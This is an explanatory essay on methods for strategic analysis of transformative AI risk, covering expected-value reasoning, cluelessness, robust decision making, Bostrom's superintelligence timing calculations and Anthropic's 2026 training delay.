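# Assessing progress in strategic analysis of transformative AI risk

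## What strategic analysis of AI risk is and what it tries to produce

Strategic analysis of AI risk is research into what people should do about advanced AI, including which projects to fund, which laws to press for, and which technologies to speed up or hold back. An early public attempt was Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), a series of posts on the discussion site LessWrong. Muehlhauser then worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote for readers who already accepted that AI might cause human extinction and might also bring enormous benefits. Borrowing words from Wei Dai, another writer on the site, he asked "in what direction should we nudge the future" to get the most from a positive intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events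 in which human-level AI leads fairly quickly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

Muehlhauser's introduction contains 25 sample questions, about half of them from participants in a 2011 workshop. One is "What can we do to reduce the risk of an AI arms race?" Another is "How hard will a takeoff be?", meaning how abruptly AI would pass from human level to something far beyond it. These questions, one about action and the other about the world, depend on each other. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, diplomats will have no time to negotiate once it has begun, so any treaty has to exist beforehand. Nine years later, Muehlhauser still found very little consensus on questions of this kind.

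### Why the work rests on argument

Muehlhauser relied on argument because nobody can experiment with AI the way medical researchers test a drug, by giving it to one group of patients, withholding it from another and comparing the results. One cannot "try" several intelligence explosions and keep the best, so people have to predict how things will develop and choose based on those predictions.

That also removes the usual way of finding out who was right. Suppose governments slow AI development and the transition goes well. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so nobody can tell whether the slowdown helped or the danger was small all along. Results can also come too late. Advice given in 2012 about an event in the 2030s can't be judged until two decades later, when the money is spent and the laws are in force. Some advice can never be judged, either because it concerns a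 situation that doesn't arise, such as one company getting far ahead of the rest, or because humanity goes extinct and nobody is left to judge it.

Readers of the 2012 series saw that this was partly a problem of method. One commenter asked how people in other fields answer strategy questions, and whether there was a better way to combine probability estimates from several people.

### The main terms

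Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition is about effects, so it leaves open how the systems work. An example would be AI that speeds up research so much that a century of technological progress takes only a few years, a possibility that William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss in work summarised on Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*

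A strategic consideration is a fact or argument that bears on whether an action would help or harm. One example is when transformative AI will arrive. In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Clarke (2022) points out that if it is close, slowly building a large field of experts looks less promising, because the experts will arrive after the decisions have been made.

An intermediate goal is more specific than "make AI go better", so people can act on it, but broad enough to organise a field around, unlike a single grant or bill. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) names a few that seemed to him clearly worth pursuing, such as making more people aware of how hard it is to be highly confident that a complex AI system is safe and secure. He was then leading AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, and had spent hundreds of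 hours discussing candidate goals with experienced people. For most candidates, they could not agree even on whether success would do more good than harm.

Muehlhauser felt the lack of strategic clarity, which means knowing which intermediate goals are worth pursuing well enough to act on it. For instance, a funder who knew whether faster or slower AI progress lowers the risk would know whether to pay for a campaign to slow it down. That funder could also pay skilled campaigners who have no interest in the long-term future of humanity. Muehlhauser did not think Open Philanthropy needed experts to agree before it committed large sums, though he took their disagreement as a sign that the questions were hard and unresolved.

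A worldview investigation is a long report that tries to give a best-guess answer, usually a number, to one large strategic question. In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, Muehlhauser (2022) cites Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* as an example. That report is about 90 pages long, while Open Philanthropy's reports on when transformative AI will arrive total well over a thousand. Muehlhauser advises investigators to address the large question directly and reach a quantitative answer, even one that is "unjustified in many ways" and will need revision.

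### What it is not

Strategic analysis is easy to confuse with tactical policy work and technical alignment research, since the same people often do more than one of them. One worry, for example, is that companies will neglect safety to be first. A strategist asks whether less competition would lower the danger overall or only let a less careful developer take the lead. Someone doing tactical work accepts the goal of reducing competition and looks for a plan to achieve it. Clarke's example is a tool for distributing the benefits of AI widely, which would weaken the incentive to be first. Other people then turn the plan into a precise request, work out which official should hear it and when, and finally carry it out.

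Technical alignment researchers work on the AI systems themselves. Muehlhauser defines their problem as creating systems that reliably do what their designers want, even when the systems become much more capable than the designers. Solving this problem would not settle who should build such systems, how fast, or under whose control.

The boundaries of strategic analysis are blurry, because it draws on both technical work and policy advice. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) explains that a causal account of how an AI system could go wrong, which is technical work, shows strategists where someone could intervene. An adviser who knows what a government would never accept can save a strategist months of work. Clarke also warns against equating "strategic" with "broad". How much computation the human brain performs is a narrow question, but some researchers use the answer to estimate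 when transformative AI will arrive, and that date affects nearly everything else.

### Who does it

In 2012 the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford did much of this work. Open Philanthropy began making grants in AI governance around 2015 and later set up its own worldview investigations team, where Carlsmith, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and others wrote long reports. The field was still tiny in January 2022, when Clarke guessed that about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects, and only some of them did strategy.

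Several of the older groups have closed. Forethought's *Donate* lists the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's worldview team among them. Forethought, a nonprofit founded by Davidson, MacAskill, Max Dalton and Amrit Sidhu-Brar, started work in mid-2024 and modeled itself on both. It published more than 20 papers in its first year, including one by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group might use AI to seize power. In 2026, Forethought's researchers wrote in *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* that they were very interested in getting AI to do strategic analysis.

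The AI Futures Project, another small nonprofit, produces mainly forecasts and detailed scenarios. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, previously did scenario planning at OpenAI. Most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. Forethought had two donors when it announced its launch (Forethought, 2025). Because these organisations have so few people and funders, and researchers move between them, agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations would be.

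### Four things the work can produce

A recommendation tells somebody what to do. For example, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends that the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify. In its scenario, this delays superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually every mental task) from 2030 to 2040. In an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo defended recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Stein-Perlman instead judges a plan by how much trying to implement it would improve important decisions. By that standard, a wise plan that everyone ignores is worth little. The two standards can be reconciled by judging the content of the advice separately from the choice to spend effort promoting it. A recommendation succeeds if following it makes the arrival of transformative AI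 go better than the available alternatives would have.

A model is a calculation that turns stated assumptions into a result. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. It extends that trend and adjusts it for shortages of chips, investment or staff, which would slow it, and for AI's own contribution to AI research, which would speed it up. The modellers run the calculation many times with different settings to get a spread of dates for each milestone. Only some of the settings rest on data. The modellers call the others intuitive guesses, and readers can change them on a website. They argue that they have to weigh many considerations anyway, and a model lets them do it in the open instead of in their heads. The result can be quite sensitive to how the model is built.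 Changes since their previous model moved the median date for fully automated coding about three to five years later, and the modellers attribute most of that shift to better modelling of AI research rather than to new evidence. A model succeeds if it includes the factors that matter, connects them correctly and lets a critic find the assumption on which the result depends.

A forecast is a probability or a date that somebody endorses, and it need not match the output of the forecaster's own model. Eli Lifland, who helped build the AI Futures Model, ran it with his preferred settings and got a median of late 2030. His own forecast was mid-2032, because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and it left out possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's intuition was for earlier dates than the model gave, but he mostly deferred to the model. Three months later, in the AI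 Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Without a definition like this, nobody could say whether the forecast had come true. Forecasting succeeds if, over many questions, events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and the probabilities are definite enough to be useful.

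A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future might unfold. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented *AI 2027* (2025) as their best guess, drawing on trends, wargames and expert feedback. Other researchers use scenarios without claiming that any one of them is likely. In *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, Convergence Analysis (2024) proposes using scenarios to compare strategies under uncertainty, because it believes that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions in this area. A commenter on Muehlhauser's 2012 introduction had earlier recommended planning for different takeoff speeds with scenarios rather than probabilities, because there was little useful data. A scenario succeeds if it helps readers notice and prepare for something they would otherwise have missed, even if events turn out differently.

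A document can belong to more than one of these categories, and then it needs more than one kind of test. *AI 2040* is a scenario written to recommend a slowdown. One reader praised its detail but objected that it has no branch in which the US government takes over the AI companies, which the reader thought politically quite likely. That is a criticism of the scenario, and the slowdown might still be a good idea even if the criticism is right.

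### Probability and expected value

Most strategic arguments depend on several uncertain steps, and researchers use probabilities to keep track of them. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. The chance that a whole chain of events occurs is the chance of the first event multiplied by the conditional probability of each later one. A commenter on the 2012 series with ties to the Future of Humanity Institute recalled that people there had estimated the chance of AI this century, of an intelligence explosion given AI, and of disaster given an explosion. The commenter recalled estimates of between 20 and 80 percent for each step and a product of roughly 10 to 20 percent. For example, with invented figures for the three steps, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16.

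The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If disaster scores 0 and every other future scores 100, doing nothing has an expected value of 84. A safety rule that cuts the probability of the last step from 0.4 to 0.3 would lower the chance of disaster to 0.12 and raise the expected value to 88. But the rule might also drive developers into a secret race, raising the probability of the middle step from 0.5 to 0.7. The chance of disaster would then be 0.168 and the expected value 83.2, slightly worse than doing nothing. An adviser who thinks the race is as likely as not would average 88 and 83.2, get 85.6, and recommend the rule. An adviser who puts the chance of a race above five in six would recommend doing nothing.

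## Whether many considerations can be combined into one recommendation

The adviser weighing the safety rule recommended it, but would have opposed it if the chance of a secret race had been above five in six (about 83 percent). If the evidence supports a chance between 20 and 70 percent, the advice is the same anywhere in that range. But if 90 percent is just as believable, the adviser is guessing about whether to recommend the rule.

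A recommendation is well supported if plausible changes in the inputs and the known objections don't change its sign. The sign is positive if the action does more good than harm compared with the alternative, and negative if it does more harm. An adviser can know the sign without knowing the size of the effect. A company that finds a hole in its computer security can't tell whether fixing it will prevent one theft or ten, but should fix it anyway. Uncertainty about the sign is more troublesome than uncertainty about the size, because extra money and effort may only add to the harm. The people Muehlhauser consulted were unsure of the sign for most of the intermediate goals they discussed.

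### Crucial considerations

In the influential talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute, discussed arguments that reverse a plan. He described a hiker with a map and compass who is working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load. The hiker then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. Until the hiker finds north, getting the amount of water right is pointless, and a lighter pack may only mean walking faster in the wrong direction.

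On his slides, Bostrom defined a crucial consideration as one that "radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal". Economic growth is such a subgoal for many people who want to improve the world. Someone who makes a process slightly more efficient adds a little to growth, which looks like a small good deed. But if the main effect is to speed up AI, Bostrom said, the improvement might make the world worse in expectation.

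An incomplete list of considerations can be worse than none, because a person with two good arguments may start a campaign, while a person with no list probably does nothing unusual. If there are three considerations and each one reverses the advice, a person who has found only the first will happen to be right, but a person who has found the first two will be wrong. The gaps in a list are also unlikely to be random, because people tend to notice some considerations before others. For example, the direct effect of a law is easier to see than the reaction of a foreign rival.

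The danger is in treating an unfinished list of considerations as finished. Someone who knew how much to distrust the list would do no worse, on average, by making it longer, so ignorance is not an advantage in itself.

### An invented example: slowing AI by a year

Suppose a government is deciding whether to delay development of the most capable AI systems by a year. It cares only about the risk of an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The figures here are invented. Without a delay, the risk is 10 percent. A delay lowers it to 9 percent by giving researchers more time to make the systems safe, but if a less careful rival uses the year to take the lead, the risk is 12 percent. The probability that a delay lets the rival take the lead is *q*.

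The risk with a delay, in percent, is 9 × (1 − *q*) + 12 × *q*, or 9 + 3*q*. That is below 10 only if *q* is below 1/3.

Then somebody points out that courts, regulators and parliaments would also gain a year to prepare. Suppose this cuts both delay figures by one point, to 8 and 11 percent. The risk with the delay is now 8 + 3*q* percent, and the delay helps if *q* is below 2/3.

| Probability that a rival takes the lead | Risk without delay | Risk with delay, first version | Risk with delay, counting institutions |
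|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 11.4% | 10.4% |

At *q* = 0.5 the advice changes from "don't delay" to "delay", although nobody has learned anything new about the rival. Another consideration could change it back. For example, chips would keep improving during the year, so AI might advance suddenly once the delay ended. If that added a point to both delay figures, the threshold would return to 1/3.

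The advice is more robust at the other two values. At *q* = 0.2, with institutions counted, the delay wins by 1.4 points, so a single new objection would have to be larger than the institutional effect to overturn it. A rough test might therefore be to compare the margin with the size of the considerations found so far, assuming the missing ones are of a similar size.

### The argument that no such sum can guide action

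Some philosophers doubt that this assumption can ever be justified. They argue that the considerations missing from the list may matter as much as those on it, and that nothing shows that the missing ones cancel out. If so, the sum of the listed considerations is no guide to what one should do.

The example gives some support to the claim about size, since one overlooked effect doubled the threshold. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who has written a series of essays on the problem, gives a more general reason in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). DiGiovanni distinguishes uncertainty from unawareness. A government that is uncertain about its rival can estimate the probability that the rival takes the lead. It is unaware of consequences that nobody has thought of, or that people have imagined only vaguely, and it can't estimate these one by one. DiGiovanni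 is writing for impartial altruists, who give weight to all consequences, however distant. Fewer of the missing consequences matter to someone who cares mostly about the next twenty years.

One reply accepts that large considerations are missing and looks for actions that leave room to respond when they are found. The benefit of being able to decide later, with more information, is called option value. In 2014, Bostrom suggested remedies that included acting cautiously, investing in more analysis and building society's capacity to deliberate wisely. More recently, in a July 2026 open letter, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that society may need the "option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI who reprinted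 the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, noted that people could therefore sign it without agreeing on whether it was time to slow down.

Keeping an option open is itself an action and can have unforeseen effects. Option value is a good reason to prefer a reversible step to a similarly promising irreversible one, but it doesn't show that the reversible step is better than doing nothing.

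The claim that nothing makes the missing considerations cancel is harder to assess, because some of them probably do. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) separates simple from complex cases. In a simple case, helping a stranger across the road may hold up traffic, which changes when couples meet and so which children are born. One of their descendants could be a tyrant, but walking past the stranger could lead to a tyrant too, and there is no reason to think either outcome more likely. Greaves's argument, the symmetry reply, is that in such cases people may treat the unknown effects as balanced and decide based on the effects they can foresee.

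Complex cases are different because there are specific reasons to expect effects in each direction, and those reasons don't mirror each other. A slowdown gives regulators time to prepare but also gives a rival time to catch up, and there is no reason to expect these two mechanisms to be equally strong. Symmetry therefore lets us ignore accidental effects like the tyrant, but not effects like the rival catching up, and most of what strategists argue about resembles the second kind. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that even accidental effects therefore remain a problem.

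Andreas Mogensen, another philosopher, shows in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) how this kind of doubt can prevent a calculation from producing a recommendation. Suppose the evidence can only narrow *q* to a range from 0.2 to 0.5. In the first version of the example, delay is better at 0.2 and worse at 0.5. Under the maximality rule, which Mogensen takes to be plausible, an action is ruled out only if some alternative is better at every value in the range. So the rule permits both delaying and not delaying. Averaging the range would give an answer, but it would require assuming, without support, that the average is the right number to use.

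DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, restated the case from unawareness to make it easier to criticise. The argument has three premises. The first, which is normative, is that to prefer one action to another for its consequences, a person needs grounds to think that its expected value is higher, at least in the judgment of an ideal agent who could add everything up. The second is that the expected values can't be compared if a person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse. The third, which is empirical, is that our understanding is that coarse for any pair of actions. The conclusion is that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other for its consequences.

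Critics have attacked both the normative and the empirical premise. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that if the standard is the verdict of a better-informed judge, a person might have indirect evidence of that verdict. Similarly, a patient who can't follow the medical reasoning may have good reason to trust a surgeon with a long record of success. AI strategy has hardly any such record. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply in the form of a story, uses hypothetical cases to argue that the most radical readings of the conclusion are implausible. One of its characters complains that DiGiovanni never specified who "we" are.

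The empirical premise looks like the weaker of the two because it covers *any* pair of actions, so one clear counterexample would refute it. Even without one, imprecise estimates matter more when the margin between two actions is small, as it was at *q* = 0.5, and defending the premise requires showing that they also outweigh every large margin. Still, the argument seriously weakens recommendations that rest on half a percentage point, and much strategic advice may be of that kind.

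### Choosing a plan without a total

A government can't avoid the choice by suspending judgment, since allowing AI development to continue at full speed is also a policy. Robust decision making is a method for choosing when nobody can defend a single set of probabilities. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed it, and Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The method counters the last step of the sceptical argument, which concludes that nothing can guide action because the sum of the considerations is unreliable.

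Analysts use a computer model to test several candidate plans in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. In each future they record the plan's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. Then they look for what the futures where a plan does badly have in common, and change the plan to guard against it. They repeat this until they have a plan that does tolerably well across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

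The slowdown example is small enough to work out by hand. The table adds a third plan, in which the government first builds the means to monitor rivals and delays only if no rival would take the lead. Assume preparing adds 0.2 points of risk.

| Future | No delay | Delay | Prepare, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival takes the lead, institutions gain nothing | 10% | 9% | 9.2% |
| No rival takes the lead, institutions gain | 10% | 8% | 8.2% |
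| Rival would take the lead, institutions gain nothing | 10% | 12% | 10.2% |
| Rival would take the lead, institutions gain | 10% | 11% | 10.2% |

The largest regret from never delaying is 2 points, in the second future. The largest regret from delaying is also 2 points, in the third. Preparing first has a regret of 0.2 points in every future. The comparison therefore favours preparing first, which was not one of the original options, and it doesn't require a value for *q*.

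This plan depends on the monitoring. If inspectors miss the rival, the government delays anyway, and in the third future the risk is 12.2 percent, worse than under either simpler plan. An analyst would now look for ways to make the monitoring harder to evade, which is more useful than arguing over *q*.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reason in a similar way without the simulations. They aren't sure whether AI companies are about to automate their own research, or how dangerous that would be, so they look for "low-regret" policies with minimal downside if the fears prove overblown.

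Robust decision making is limited because analysts build its thousands of simulated futures from variables they have already thought of. A plan that copes with many known kinds of trouble may also cope better with unknown kinds, but a simulation can't establish that.

### Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence

Twelve years after his talk on crucial considerations, Bostrom tried to combine some of the considerations himself. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between risky surgery now, surgery later and no surgery. Superintelligence might kill everyone, but without it people will go on dying of disease and old age, at a rate of 170,000 a day.

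The first calculation compares launching at once with never launching. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases expected lifespan when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

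People may also care less about distant years than near ones. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year, those 40 years are worth about 18 years today, and the 1,400 years only about 33. The limit then falls to about 44 percent. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to about 72 percent. Changing only how people value their future can therefore turn a 50 percent risk from acceptable to unacceptable and back again.

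Waiting makes sense if safety research is reducing the risk in the meantime. These are some of the best launch times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for an initial risk of 50 percent:

| Yearly cut in the risk from safety research | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life twice as good afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once |
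| 1% | Launch at once | Wait 29.1 years | Launch at once |
| 10% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 6.7 years |
| 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.2 years |
| 90% | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.5 years |

If safety research halves the risk every year, the advice is to wait three or four years under all three sets of values. If it achieves nothing, the advice ranges from "at once" to "never", depending on the values. Whether the table supports a single recommendation therefore depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, and there is no accepted way to measure that.

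Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. He expects it to speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In one of his cases, the technology is five years away and risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once the system exists, risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first few months and 25 percent for another year, then more slowly. If the initial risk is 50 percent and the pace can be fully controlled, the best plan is to launch 1.3 years from now, which is 3.7 years earlier than the default even though it includes a pause of more than a year before launch. If the initial risk is 80 percent, the launch should come 2.2 years later than the default. Bostrom describes the usual result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", so a year's delay could be wrong today but right once the system exists.

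Medical progress also lengthens the best pause, because people who already expect to live for centuries have less reason to accept the risk. If the system is available now and the initial risk is again 50 percent, the best pause in the first of Bostrom's cases is 1.3 years. If other medical advances had already made death as rare as it is for healthy 20-year-olds, it would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent.

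In one part of the paper, Bostrom quantifies option value by adding safety tests that a dangerous system often fails and letting the decision-maker wait or launch depending on the results. In one case the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another they shorten the wait by two years and raise the risk slightly. The decision-maker is better off in all eight cases, though never by more than 3.6 percent, partly because the modeled tests are rather crude. The gain depends on people changing their plans after a failed test.

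These results all count only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. Including future generations could by itself reverse the advice. Bostrom notes that he argued in 2003 that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström read the 2026 paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy.

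That is partly because no government can simply choose a date. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause might come too early, so that people refuse to pause again when it would help. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Enforcement might need a control apparatus that pushes society towards totalitarianism, which also counts against building the option to pause. He also mentions a few possible benefits, such as more money for safety research. The paper models the benefits and harms of waiting in mathematical detail, but it doesn't estimate the probability or size of any of the 14 effects, which would determine whether a real pause does good.

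### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late 2026 Anthropic, the leading AI company that makes the Claude models, made a small version of the same choice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", if researchers used it to advance alignment.

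On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay will last at least six weeks, until January, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months.

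The AI Futures Project modelled how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median delay of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks is a large part of a company's lead over its competitors, but it hardly changes when the world will have to deal with dangerous AI.

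Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. If the company kept waiting throughout AI's takeover of AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that makes the wait 60 to 90 days. In the model, that delays full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland warns that these are medians of wide distributions.

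In the invented example, a year's delay lowered the risk by one point if no rival took the lead. If shorter delays helped in proportion, three days would lower it by less than a hundredth of a point. The direct effect of the six-week delay is so small that almost any side effect could outweigh it. Better protection against theft of the model might do more good than the postponement itself, and so might a precedent that other companies follow. If a competitor used the six weeks to overtake Anthropic, that might do more harm than the postponement does good. Lifland's model estimates the postponement but not these side effects.

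The value of the precedent depends on whether outsiders can tell that Anthropic kept its word. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay, objects that only Anthropic knows the original date and decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing for the sale of its shares. The critic does take this as evidence that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

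Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree more sharply about what to do next. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter, so they want the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing the race. Their plan, like the third one in the table, depends on finding out what the rival will do.

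Only part of this disagreement is about the rival. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it, which in the example means setting *q* to zero. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still oppose a full pause. If so, better information about China would not settle the disagreement, and the two sides would have to argue about the benefits of AI and whether anyone yet knows how to build it safely.

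## Telling progress from repetition

Strategists have argued since well before 2012 about whether anyone can build advanced AI safely. A funder considering another year of funding for that debate would want to know whether the earlier years achieved anything. New papers aren't enough to show this, because they would keep appearing whether people were learning or only repeating themselves.

### Muehlhauser's assessment in 2021

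Muehlhauser gave his assessment in 2021, when he was struggling to find good uses for grant money. The experienced people he consulted disagreed about most intermediate goals and about more basic questions, such as whether slower AI progress lowers the risk. He thought there might be even less consensus than a few years earlier. He also had the impression that people with the same long-term outlook agreed more easily on how to prevent pandemics than on what to do about AI, though long-range planning is hard in any field.

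Muehlhauser and others had done research to improve matters, but he wasn't sure it had helped much. The recent studies he found useful mostly supplied facts and estimates, such as how AI performance grows with computing power, when transformative AI might arrive and who makes the world's chips. They still left it unclear which goals were worth pursuing.

A commenter who had helped governments with long-term decisions expected to see lists of plausible goals, scenario planning and tabletop exercises, and was surprised to find very few. Almost nobody seemed to have tried this work, and staff at several research groups had said it wasn't happening. The commenter also thought it fairly easy. One goal the commenter considered sensible was to equip people with influence over AI to make good decisions when the time comes, which leads to policies such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces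 buy software.

Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work over the years without publishing it, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. He added that experts disagreed even about the commenter's goal, though some objected only that it wouldn't matter very much.

Both could be right, since work can be neglected in public and common in private. But outsiders can't read the documents, so they can't tell whether the documents failed to persuade because the arguments were weak or because the readers were stubborn. The commenter judged progress by signs that people were doing the work, while Muehlhauser judged it by whether people changed their minds.

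### Five signs of progress and how they mislead

The most obvious sign of progress is that someone finds a new consideration and the advice changes, but advice can also change for other reasons. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) describes a shift among people who care most about the very distant future. Ten years ago they mostly worked to prevent human extinction, and now many worry more about a small group using AI to take lasting control. She had seen little written about why. People she asked gave some good reasons, such as the poor state of American government. She also suspected social causes, such as that preventing concentrated power is an easier cause to share with allies who find extinction far-fetched. Hutchinson now gives the newer risks somewhat more weight, but she worries that she is partly deferring to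 the "general zeitgeist".

The consideration may also be an old one with a new name. One way to check is to look for the same reasoning in earlier writing and ask whether someone who had read that writing would already have given the new advice.

Agreement among informed people can be just as misleading. Suppose six of ten strategists favour a slowdown and four oppose it. If three of the opponents leave the field, agreement rises from 60 to 86 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. New arrivals can have the opposite effect. Muehlhauser suspected that consensus might have fallen partly because there were more experienced people, and therefore more views. Agreement also depends on who is asked. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers people who attended a summit in 2026, and a comment on it notes that anyone who thinks advanced AI is far away is less likely to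 become an AI safety leader. Agreement is better evidence if people write down their views before hearing anyone else's, and if those who change their minds can say which argument persuaded them.

Ruling out some futures looks like progress because it lets strategists plan better for the rest. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an essay written after the American CHIPS Act of 2022, argues that the strategic situation had become much clearer within a couple of years. Language models looked like a plausible route to human-level AI, only a handful of companies could afford the computing power, and China looked less and less likely to get there first.

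Some of those options reopened. Amodei estimated that Chinese models were close behind American ones by late 2026. That doesn't contradict the essay, which was about who would be first, but a strategist who had stopped planning for a close Chinese rival would have done so too early. The essay also treats it as a basic insight that misaligned AI is a greater existential risk than misuse. According to a comment on Hutchinson's post, when 16 people at the 2026 summit ranked priorities, AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned AI second. The essay's author originally expected AI to go from doing nothing very alarming to controlling the world, or giving its owners control, in a year or two, but after further reflection moved to a median of about three and a half years, with a range from six months to 15 years.

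Researchers can also make progress by checking an argument's premises and possible defeaters one at a time, but outsiders can easily confuse this with mere growth in the literature. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel said that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays still made up most of the case that AI could cause an existential accident. Many AI researchers doubted the case, but hardly any had gone through it point by point, and people outside the field were afraid of sounding ignorant. A response to the talk, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, was blunter: "We have no good critics." Well-known sceptics such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the arguments too obviously wrong to be worth their time. When critics don't examine an argument in detail, the literature on it can grow for years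 without anyone testing its weakest premise.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this sort of checking easier by dividing their argument into six claims. They argue that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. One of the claims is that these systems serve human interests partly because they depend on human labour and thought. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies, for instance, would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Oil states offer a rough test. Many ignore their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A critic could say that good institutions outlast the conditions that created them, and a defender could reply that Norway still needs its people to work. They would be disagreeing about one premise and could look for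 evidence on it.

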